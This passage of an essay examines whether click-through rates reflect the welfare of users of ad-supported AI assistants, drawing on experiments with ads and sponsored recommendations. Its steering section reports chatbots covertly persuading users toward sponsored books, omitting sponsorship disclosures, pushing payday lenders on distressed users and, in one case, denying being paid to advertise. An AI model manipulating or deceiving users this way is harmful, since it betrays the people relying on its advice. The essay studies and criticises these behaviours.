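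The boots differ from the drug because the user enjoys them. A hedonist would compare that enjoyment with what the user could have got from spending the $140 on something else. The sentence might also have been useful if it had alerted the user to an existing need, for example by explaining that worn soles slip on wet rock. Economists have had a similar disagreement about advertising in general. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, note that a rise in purchases after an ad could mean that the ad saved people the effort of searching, as George Stigler's work suggests, or that it persuaded them to buy things they didn't need, as John Kenneth Galbraith argued.

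To tell these apart, a company would have to know how the user would have fared without the sentence. It can't learn that from the clicks of people who saw the sentence, however many there are. It could instead leave the sentence out for a random half of users and ask both groups some months later about their boots and their spending.

### A user who never clicks

A person might use a free assistant every day for a year to learn Spanish and never click on an ad or a suggested question. If they can talk to their partner's family by the end, they are better off on every theory of welfare, even though their click-through rate is zero.

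A defender of revealed preference can reasonably reply that not clicking is also a choice, and that the learner preferred carrying on with the lesson to following the ad. But this reply undermines the conclusion that more clicks mean better-off users, because clicks may increase either when clicking becomes more attractive or when the alternative gets worse.

Suppose a full explanation of a grammar rule is worth 3 to the learner, and an advertiser's page on the same rule is worth 2. The learner reads the explanation and doesn't click. If the company cuts the explanation until it is worth only 1, the learner clicks and gets 2 instead of 3. They are worse off by their own preferences, even though they haven't acted on impulse, believed anything false or acquired a new desire. All three premises of the argument are true of this click, but the conclusion is false.

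The premises support a narrower conclusion. More clicks are a good sign for the people who click if the company improves the offer itself, users understand the offer, and the rest of the screen stays the same. An auction that finds a better ad to put below an unchanged answer may meet these conditions, but a system that also changes the answer fails the last one.

### Paternalism, leaving and cost

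People who defend engagement metrics can accept much of this and still object to the alternatives, for example because it would be paternalistic for a company to overrule what its users choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises a version of this problem for objective-list theories, asking who should write the list and whether it is permissible to disregard someone's preferences as misguided.

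However, a theory of welfare doesn't by itself give anyone the right to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Someone could think she is wasting her life and still think nobody has the right to stop her. Freedom to run one's own life may itself be one of the things that are good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid imposing outside standards by judging the user's behaviour against the user's own reflective preferences. But they assume the reflective side is always right, which seems too strong for a person who plans every evening and regrets never having relaxed.

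Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional mode for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it. The proposal answers the charge of paternalism fairly well, and better than their comparison with a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy. But the mode helps only those who turn it on, and someone who needs $500 by Friday is unlikely to look for a setting that will question their decision.

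The charge is also weaker against a company that merely stops maximising clicks, because the borrower can still look for a lender. The company has to choose ads and suggested questions by some rule, and ranking them by bids and predicted clicks is no more neutral than ranking them by anything else.

Users' freedom to leave, another defence, guarantees at most that a visit isn't worse for them than staying away. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users leave as soon as a visit would make them worse off than that. The engagement-maximising company still gives them no net benefit, even though they predict the future accurately. Users who underestimate the pull of impulse can end up worse off than if they had stayed away.

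Being able to leave protects users even less when a product combines good and bad parts. If an assistant's answers are worth $20 a month more to someone than the next best service, bad clicks could cost that person up to $20 a month before they had a reason to switch. Competition helps because a better alternative reduces how much a company can take from its users without losing them.

The most practical objection is that no other measure is as cheap as clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that surveys will always be more expensive and much rarer than behavioural data. Effects on welfare are even harder to measure. Anderson and colleagues would like companies to track regret and progress towards goals over weeks or months, but they acknowledge that such feedback is sparse and noisy. If someone regrets a decision in March, it is hard to know which of the previous month's conversations contributed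 to it.

Work at Meta shows how strongly time constraints favour engagement as a target. Each A/B test of its assistant takes seven days, which limits how many versions the company can try. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how a new version will affect engagement before any user has seen it. It includes a model trained to predict whether a user will come back within six hours. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the system never predicted a rise where engagement significantly fell, or the reverse. Li and colleagues write that "The optimization target is not user welfare" and that a quick return may mean the assistant was useful or that it wasn't. They use the predictions to decide which versions to test, not which to launch. But the tests measure engagement too, so only the people who review the results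 can take welfare into account.

A measure that is easy to collect can still be useful if it is reasonable evidence of welfare most of the time. Hausman and McPherson defend the use of preferences in economics on these grounds, although Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that this defence doesn't yet fully solve the problem. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends the rival view that satisfying informed preferences is what welfare is, not just evidence of it. The dispute matters less for clicks than for economics as a whole, because even if welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, a click is only fallible evidence of such a preference.

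How well clicks show what is good for the user depends on the content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A company could use a few surveys to find out where this holds. If satisfaction rises with session length, engagement is probably a fair guide. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. Design changes also provide clues. If a platform starts to play the next video automatically and people watch much more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science, the gossip is probably more moreish. If the platform instead adds suggested breaks, users who leave as soon as they reach one had probably already seen enough.

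### Asking people to choose between a ticket and cash

Economists can also measure how much a choice is worth to the person who made it. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), Allu and Kagan asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to search a catalogue of about 4,000 events for one they would like to attend. One group used menus and a search box, as on an ordinary ticket site. Another told a chatbot what they wanted, and a third had both.

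After choosing an event, participants chose between a ticket and cash, for amounts from $0 to $50 in steps of $5. One participant in 20 then received their choice for one randomly picked amount. This gave everyone a reason to answer honestly, because someone who values a ticket at $30 but claims to prefer $10 in cash may end up with the $10.

| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
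| Search time (minutes) | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with event (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

People who had only the chatbot spent the most time searching, were the least satisfied, and valued their events least. In the whole sample, though, the only statistically significant difference in value was between them and people who had both the chatbot and the menu (p = 0.024). The differences in value were much larger among the 35% of participants who began with no particular event in mind. In this group, chatbot-only users valued their choice $15.89 less than menu users did and $21.14 less than people who had both. Newer AI models did no better than an older one.

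Part of the reason seems to be that chat users couldn't see what was available. On average they searched 1.1 of the catalogue's three categories, compared with 1.9 for menu users. One asked for food events, which the catalogue didn't have. Chat users were also more likely to pick one of the first ten events they saw (63% compared with 49%). Allu and Kagan caution that these habits may not have caused the lower valuations, because people who search widely may differ in other ways.

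The experiment is good evidence that an interface can hold people's attention longer while leaving them with something they value less. It also bears on the premise that clicks are free choices, because everyone chose freely from the same catalogue, yet what they ended up with depended on how the system presented it. However, the study included no ads, didn't test whether CTR predicts value, and had participants use each interface only once. Participants also valued the tickets before going to the event, so the figures measure how much they expected to enjoy it. The borrower in the earlier example might likewise have valued the loan highly on the day they took it out.

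Allu and Kagan found that valuations and satisfaction surveys mostly agreed, which suggests that companies could learn much of this from surveys alone. The two measures may have agreed partly because participants answered both within minutes of choosing. Researchers have used a similar choice between a product and cash to study sponsored recommendations, which the next section discusses.

### Facebook with and without ads

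Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the effect of ads over a much longer period. Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users. In spring 2022, the researchers offered users in 13 countries a random amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. Users knew that Facebook would honour a random sample of the accepted offers. From 53,083 answers, the researchers estimated the amount at which half the users would refuse to give up Facebook for a month, both for those who saw ads and for those who didn't.

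The median value of Facebook was $31.95 a month for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). The data are compatible with anything from ads lowering the median value by about $3.06 a month to raising it by $1.25. The study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least $3.18, or about 10% of the median value. That happens to equal Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide, although it earned $16.10 per user in the United States and Canada. The study could therefore have missed a harm of $2 a month, which would be small next to what people get from Facebook but considerable next to what Facebook earns from their attention to ads.

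People with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, a difference not plausibly due to chance. If time spent were the measure of welfare, this would mean that ads made Facebook clearly worse for its users, but the valuations show no clear effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the valuations the better measure. They can't say why people spent less time on Facebook. Ads may have sent them to other websites or replaced posts that would have kept them scrolling.

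The finding is evidence against the view that ordinary ads in a feed make a service much less valuable to the typical user, but it is weaker evidence about clicks. According to Collis's slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, the study measures only direct effects, and a full analysis should also consider people who click on an ad and buy something. That analysis would include the borrower's fees and the hiker's unneeded boots. Facebook's ads also appear between posts, not below an answer to a personal question.

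The price people demand for giving something up is an imperfect measure of how much it benefits them. Parfit's addict would want a lot of money to go without the drug for a month because stopping would be painful, even though starting was a mistake. If users value Facebook partly because stopping would be painful, both groups' valuations would be too high.

The study is also limited because only 2 to 3% of the people who saw the invitation completed the survey, although the researchers weighted the answers to represent all users. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and a fifth did so during the research. Because ads fund Facebook, comparing individual users with and without ads doesn't show what would happen if Facebook removed ads for everyone.

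Finally, a median barely reflects large losses in a small group. If ads greatly harmed one user in 100 and didn't affect the other 99, the median valuation would barely change. The researchers found no significant difference within any region, or among lighter and heavier users, but they didn't look separately at people in debt.

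## When an assistant steers users towards sponsored products

Steering means shifting a user's choice towards an option because it makes money for the company or a sponsor. Facebook's ads appear between posts that other people wrote, so users can tell the ads from the posts and scroll past them. An assistant could instead promote a product within the text of its own answer. Users may be happy with a product they were steered to, so high click-through rates and good satisfaction scores don't rule out steering.

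OpenAI places ChatGPT's ads below the answer and says the ads don't influence it. The experiments described here tested a different design, in which researchers instructed an assistant to favour sponsors as it wrote. They show what language models can do when a company asks them to promote something, but not that OpenAI gives such instructions or that a model trained on clicks would behave the same way.

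### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a hiker asks an assistant for help choosing between two pairs of waterproof boots. One costs $90 and the other costs $140, and the maker of the $140 pair pays the assistant's company for each sale. The assistant informs the hiker if it describes both pairs accurately, gives both prices and leaves the choice open. It persuades the hiker rationally if it argues for the more expensive pair with true and relevant reasons, such as a thicker sole for rocky ground. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, and notes that manipulation seems morally problematic in a way that rational persuasion does not.

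Manipulation is harder to define. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses an account by the philosopher Robert Noggle. Roughly, one person manipulates another by intentionally influencing their beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of what the influencer considers correct. For example, a shop assistant manipulates a customer by hinting that the cheap boots leak, knowing they are sound, to earn a commission. It wouldn't be manipulation if the shop assistant sincerely but wrongly believed that the boots leaked. Noggle's account is narrower than that of many writers, who treat manipulation as any persuasion that doesn't work through reasons, a definition that would include a pleasant photograph of the boots.

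An assistant can manipulate users without saying anything false. The examples of manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) include exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating those of another. An assistant could write three warm sentences about the $140 boots and call the $90 pair "a basic option". Each description might be defensible on its own, but together they would distort the hiker's comparison.

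Noggle's account fits a company that tells its assistant to talk down the cheaper boots, because the company intends the hiker to undervalue them. It fits less well if engineers reward a model for clicks and the model starts to undersell some products because that wording got more clicks. The hiker is misled just as much, but the distortion may not have been intended by anyone. One could conclude that the company was careless rather than manipulative, or that a definition of manipulation suited to machines should consider the effect on the user and ignore intentions.

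### What conversation adds

On a search page, advertisers write the ads and the search company ranks the other results. An AI assistant can both advise users and advertise to them in the same conversation. For example, it might explain to a hiker how to prevent blisters and then recommend a sponsor's boots, leaving the hiker no obvious point at which to become more sceptical.

An assistant can also adapt its wording to the user. A shop's search ad has to appeal to everyone who types "hiking boots", but an assistant may know that a user has weak ankles and is nervous about a first long trip. It can use those facts to find better boots or to make the sponsored pair sound like the obvious choice.

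Finally, the assistant may not mention alternatives. A search company that puts a sponsored pair first usually still lists the others further down, but if an assistant recommends only one pair, the hiker may never learn that the $90 boots exist. Outsiders would also struggle to check for these omissions, since each conversation is different and an honest judgement could produce the same answer.

### A bookshop with a persuasive chatbot

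Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much these features matter. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, with the expectation of receiving it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored. There were five groups of about 400 people:

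- **Search:** an ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot had the same aim, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" labels.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

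After choosing, participants rated the experience and decided whether to keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after debriefing | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 4.00 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 4.19 |
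| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 4.16 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 4.11 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 4.11 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat didn't significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them more than doubled it. Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the effect didn't differ significantly between models.

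The chatbots rarely made clearly false claims. In the chat persuasion group, they wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and were far more likely to connect it to the user's stated tastes. They gave unsponsored books more warnings and caveats, and often described them without giving any reason to read them. Users chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of this underselling. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Nearly every sponsored book got extravagant praise, so the data can't show how much the praise contributed.

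The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The warning and labels may still have an effect, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The labelled test also took place about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the participants may have differed a little. Even with the warning and labels, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book.

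Few people noticed the steering. In the chat persuasion group, 22.3% reported any bias. Those who did usually identified the right books, so the main difficulty seems to be suspecting bias at all. Even in the labelled group, only 39.9% reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Some participants may also have thought that promotion disclosed in advance didn't count as bias.

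The chatbot was less persuasive with concealment, but it still led 40.7% of people to a sponsored book. With concealment, the share who noticed bias was not significantly higher than in the search group, which had no chatbot.

### Whether the readers were worse off

The results include evidence against harm. People in the chat persuasion group were slightly more satisfied than those who used search, about as confident that their book was a good fit, and no less likely to keep it when offered $1. Allowing for chance, the data rule out a drop of more than about 5 percentage points in the share who kept their book, compared with search. If the chatbot had pressured people into choosing books they didn't want, many more of them should have taken the money.

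However, a single offer of $1 is a crude test. Suppose a reader would have chosen a book worth $6 to them, but the chatbot led them to one worth $2. They would refuse $1 for either book, so the test would miss the $4 loss. Allu and Kagan's experiment with event tickets offered many different amounts, so it could have detected such a loss. The persuasion could also have inflated the readers' valuations. Nobody had yet read their book, and someone who has just read that a novel is perfect for them will probably value it more for the next few minutes.

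The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so the chatbot promoted them regardless of which book suited the reader. About 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book in the chat persuasion group than in the chat placement group. Being steered to a random book was unlikely to be much of a loss, because every book the chatbot could recommend was among the closest matches to a search. The same influence could do much more damage with worse products.

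The debriefing lowered the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. Most people had already taken the dollar, so the drop was larger as a fraction of those who still had their book. In the chat persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, or about one in six, while 5 people switched the other way. In the search group, 10 of about 133 gave theirs up.

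The books hadn't changed, so these people were reacting to how they had come to choose them. Some may have realised that the description had oversold the book, while others may have liked the book as much as before but resented the influence. Keep rates also fell by about 3 points in the chat placement group, where the descriptions were neutral, so resentment or distrust probably explains part of the drop. The debriefing is therefore better evidence that people object to being steered than that steering left them with a bad book.

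### Expensive flights and payday loans

In the book experiment, the sponsored choice cost the reader nothing extra. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a sharper conflict, where the sponsored option cost about twice as much. They had 23 language models each act as a travel site's assistant and recommend one of two flights. The system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, suggested favouring the sponsors but didn't require it. The customers were simulated, so the results show what models recommend and not what people would buy.

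Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor.

To separate the customer's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the commission. They modelled the chance that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

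σ(α − β × extra cost ÷ wealth + γ × commission in dollars)

σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, α is the model's default leaning towards the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the customer's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. An extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β will recommend the more expensive flight mainly to richer customers. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

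*Just Ask for a Table*, a follow-up study by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The model apparently followed the suggestion whenever the customer could afford the sponsored product, rather than calculating how to earn the company the most money. This spares poorer customers some of the cost, but Wu and colleagues point out that people might then have to pretend to be poorer to get good advice.

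In another test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes mentioned a more expensive sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the sponsored one, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight in the first test but almost never disclosed the sponsorship in this one, so good behaviour in one respect is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

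In the most worrying test, a user in serious financial trouble, like the borrower in the previous section, asked for advice, and the system prompt told the assistant to promote certain payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can take such an instruction into account and still decide that the loan would not help.

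### A short request from the user

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models. They also tried adding a short request to the customer's message.

| Added request | Sponsored choices, open-weight models | Sponsored choices, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
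| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the most successful request also told the assistant to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from giving the assistant a clear rule that excludes the sponsored flight. Such a rule is easy to give when comparing two similar flights, but there is no equally simple one for choosing a good novel or comfortable boots.

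Telling the assistant to disregard its sponsors also worked well, and users could do this for any product. But they won't think to do it unless they suspect there are sponsors, and most readers in the book experiment suspected nothing. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask for neutral comparisons, which would be cheap but would leave the responsibility with users.

Companies can also instruct their assistants to put the customer first, but this worked less reliably. In the follow-up, it reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it helped with many models, but it usually made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommend the sponsored flight more often, sometimes more than 90% of the time.

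The follow-up replicated the payday loan result. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 conversations and the OpenAI models in all 200. Maier and colleagues didn't test whether users could prevent this by asking. They argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers, so protection has to come from the model's safety training.

The percentages in these studies are rough because they depend on another language model's judgment of what each reply recommends. On the same replies to the flight question, one judge counted 47% as sponsored recommendations and another counted 71%, though the large drop after a request for a table appeared with every judge. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the rates don't describe today's assistants. The wide differences between models may be the more lasting result, because they mean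 each assistant needs its own test.

### Instructions, training and clicks

In all these experiments, the model had instructions to favour sponsors. A company could also change the model itself. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which advertisers pay to adjust "brand-specific neurons", the parts of a model whose activity affects how readily it recommends a brand. The design accounts for users' utility as well as revenue, so heavy promotion becomes more expensive if it makes answers worse. But an inspector could not detect the sponsorship by reading the system prompt.

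Training on clicks would work differently, because a model rewarded for clicks on product links would learn to recommend whatever people click, whoever sells it. This would favour sponsors only if the reward counted only their links or gave them more weight. The earlier cases at Meta, Baidu and ByteDance suggest that a model can learn unwanted habits from a click reward without being instructed to. Describing the alternatives less favourably could be one of those habits, since it seems to have worked on the book buyers, but these experiments don't test that.

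### Ads that users mistake for advice

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied ads in more ordinary conversations than those of the book buyers, who had come to shop. They built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers. In sessions of about half an hour, including surveys, 179 people used it for short tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer.

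When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people rated the version with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the version with no ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for citations. About half of the people in the labelled groups didn't notice the label, and only a handful clicked it. Many more questioned the chatbot about the products or asked it to leave them out. One participant reported that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

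Their opinion changed once the survey raised the subject of advertising. Many then described ads in answers as manipulative, intrusive or biased, and 22 people said the ads had reduced their trust. The favourable ratings therefore depended partly on people not knowing that the answers contained ads. The negative comments may be somewhat exaggerated, since a series of questions about advertising prompts people to think of objections. Each group also had only about 30 people, and the chatbot advertised whenever it could, which a commercial service might not do.

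In one case, the chatbot added an ad to a teacher's cover letter, in a sentence where the teacher praised the design tool Canva for helping to create classroom materials. The teacher noticed it and complained. If the teacher had sent the letter unchanged, an employer would have read an ad written in the teacher's voice.

In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) calls the underlying problem the "fake friend dilemma", which arises when users believe that an assistant is acting in their best interest while it is serving other goals. Erickson illustrates it with a person who tells ChatGPT about feeling low and worthless. One reply suggests a refreshing Pepsi, another suggests a particular antidepressant, and the worst suggests vodka. Erickson designed the prompts to produce these replies, so they are warnings about a possible future and not evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

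The antidepressant is probably the hardest case, because it might help. The person couldn't tell whether the suggestion came from medical knowledge or from a payment. Erickson cites research finding that people become more sceptical when they know someone is trying to persuade them. Advice that seems to come from a friend doesn't prompt that scepticism, and people may be least cautious when they are in distress.

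### Whether steering wrongs a satisfied user

Suppose the hiker buys the $140 boots, likes them and never learns about the sponsor. On some theories of welfare, the hiker has lost very little. Many people would still think the assistant's company had done something wrong, and the argument for that view is mainly about trust.

Someone who asks for advice relies on the adviser to base the choice on what matters to them. When an assistant steers a hiker towards a sponsor's boots, the sponsor's payment influences the choice, but the assistant presents it as a judgement about the hiker's needs. If the boots turn out well, that is partly luck, since the assistant would have praised a worse pair just as warmly for the same fee. Similarly, a patient might object on learning that a drug company had paid their doctor to prescribe a drug, even if the drug worked, because the doctor's judgement was for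 sale when the patient was relying on it.

The hiker also didn't consent to biased advice, because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about. A free service can reasonably show ads, and users have some choice about seeing them. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that when ChatGPT's ads began, people could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. But agreeing to see ads doesn't mean agreeing to biased advice.

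The conflict of interest affects honest recommendations too. Once users know that some recommendations are paid for but can't tell which, they have reason to discount all of them, and may ignore good advice that would have helped them.

**Human sales staff do the same.** Shop assistants earn commission, praise what they are told to sell and don't send customers to a cheaper shop. If this is acceptable, it seems odd to hold software to a higher standard. This argument is convincing for a chatbot on a bootmaker's own website, where customers know it represents the seller. It is weaker for a general assistant that the same person also asks about a rash, a contract and a cover letter. Doctors and lawyers sell services too, but we expect them to put the client first because the client depends on their judgement. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes extending that expectation to conversational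 agents by designing them as "digital fiduciaries". The disagreement is therefore largely about which human role an assistant resembles, and companies influence the answer by how they present the assistant.

One instruction in an assistant's system prompt could also bias millions of conversations in the same direction, whereas a pushy salesperson influences a few dozen customers a day, who can ask someone else.

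One view is that disclosure is enough, because an adult who knows that a product is sponsored and still wants it has made a free choice. On this view, the labels didn't fail just because 55.5% of the warned participants chose a sponsored book, since they may have liked the sound of it. That is a fair point, and it would be wrong to judge a label only by how many sales it prevents.

But after the debriefing, the labelled group's keep rate fell by as much as the rates of the groups that had received no warning. Apparently, people had wanted to know more than they could learn from the labels. A "Sponsored" label shows who paid, but not that the chatbot gave the other books shorter and duller descriptions because nobody had paid for them. A notice could explain this, but a company might find it easier to stop the practice than to disclose it. Labels also don't help people who don't notice them,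 and about half the people in Tang and colleagues' study didn't.

If two pairs of boots are equally good, the assistant still has to mention one first, and putting the sponsored pair first does the hiker no harm. This describes the book experiment fairly well, but not flights at twice the price or payday loans. Sponsors in a real market also aren't random, because the advertiser that can pay most for a sale is often the one that makes most from it, which may mean that the product is excellent or that it is overpriced. An assistant could test whether products are comparable by ranking them without the payments and using the payments only to break ties, which would also leave it no reason to undersell the alternatives.

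The trust argument is much weaker against a clearly labelled ad below an answer that would have been the same without it. The hiker can still be annoyed by the ad or buy something foolish, but the ad hasn't influenced the advice above it. Erickson thinks society could be relieved if ads in assistants went no further than that. He adds that if companies find they can't technically separate paid mentions from ordinary ones, that may be a reason to keep ads out of the answers altogether.

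## What click rates can and cannot warn of

People whom an assistant has steered towards a sponsor may be perfectly satisfied, so a company can't rely on complaints to learn that something is wrong. Click-through rates can help. They make a poor target, because a system trained to raise them will find the cases where a higher rate is worse for users. But a metric used as a warning sign only has to change more often when something is harming users than when nothing is, because a person looks for the cause before anyone acts.

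Suppose a harmful change gets into an assistant's ads in 20 weeks out of 1,000. An alarm based on CTR goes off in 80% of those weeks and, by chance, in 5% of the other 980. That makes 16 real alarms and 49 false ones, so about one alarm in four is real. An alarm is therefore too weak a reason to retrain a model, but it easily justifies spending an afternoon reading the ads. The alarm also misses four of the harmful weeks, so the ads may be harmful even when it doesn't go off.

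### How users learn to ignore ads

People who click on a few disappointing ads may stop paying attention to ads at all, which researchers call ad blindness. Good experiences can have the opposite effect, called ad sightedness. Both are hard to measure because CTR also depends on which ads are currently shown. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google's search ads group separated these changes in users from the effect of the current ads.

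Researchers randomly divided users, identified by browser cookies, into two groups. For about three months, one group saw the usual ads while the other saw a different number of ads or ads from a different ranking system. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in CTR had to come from what users had experienced earlier.

In an invented example, one group sees the usual ads and has a CTR of 0.68%, while a second group sees twice as many ads and has a CTR of 0.50%. An ordinary A/B test would give only these two figures, and much of the gap between them may arise because the extra ads are weaker. If both groups then see the usual ads, and the CTR is 0.68% for the first group and 0.64% for the second, the second group has become about 6% less willing to click.

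This design produces no result until the three months are over, so the researchers added a way to follow the change as it happened. Each day, they picked a new random set of people who normally saw the usual ads and showed them the experimental ads for that day only. These people saw the same ads that day as the long-term group, but only the long-term group had weeks of experience with them.

The conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click drifted up or down and then settled at a new level. The paper attributes the drift to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to.

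The effects were strong on smartphones, so Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. It extended one of these cuts to another tenth of its traffic each week for ten weeks. According to the paper, as quoted in the Gwern.net essay *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, each new group's CTR jumped at once compared with users who kept the old number of ads, then kept climbing as people got used to better ads. Google estimated that it would earn more in the long run by showing fewer ads.

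The study is good evidence that clicks can reveal earlier bad experiences, at least among users who stay. Suppose 9,000 contented users click on 0.7% of ads and 1,000 annoyed users click on 0.2%. The overall CTR is 0.65%. If all the annoyed users leave, it rises to 0.7%, because the click log doesn't include the visits they no longer make. The essay points out that Google's paper doesn't report how the cut affected the number of people who left. Its author tested the effect of ads on traffic to Gwern.net in 2017 by switching banner ads on and off in random two-day blocks, and estimated that showing ads to every visitor would reduce traffic by 14%.

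A falling CTR is also weak evidence of ad blindness without Google's comparison. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) found that the first quarter of impressions, which went to people with short histories of seeing ads, produced nearly half of all clicks, so their CTR was almost three times that of the rest. As an assistant's users got used to ads, its average CTR could fall in the same way, even if no ad had disappointed anyone.

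The same problem affects the number of ads that people close. In March 2026, OpenAI cited low dismissal rates and steady measures of trust as support for moving its advertising pilot into the next phase. EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* later reported that the number of users closing ads had halved since February, and took this as a sign that the ads had become more relevant. They may have, but people also stop closing ads when they no longer notice them. OpenAI could check by showing the same ads to its usual users and to a random group that had seen no ads until then. If the usual users closed fewer, relevance couldn't explain the difference.

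### An experiment with one to six ads

Google's study tracked clicks, while *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examined other effects of showing more ads. For 66 days from September 2023, a large Android app store in an Asian country put between one and six sponsored results above its ordinary search results. It randomly assigned 5,057,952 users to the six versions, half of them to the one-ad version. Advertisers paid per installation of their app, and the paper doesn't report clicks.

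| Sponsored results | Revenue per user (one ad = 100) | Apps installed per user | Users who searched on a given day | Searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.19 | 4.95% | 5.14 |
| 2 | 116 | 3.15 | 4.92% | 5.16 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.13 | 4.89% | 5.30 |
| 4 | 130 | 3.10 | 4.87% | 5.31 |
| 5 | 138 | 3.06 | 4.85% | 5.28 |
| 6 | 143 | 3.03 | 4.84% | 5.31 |

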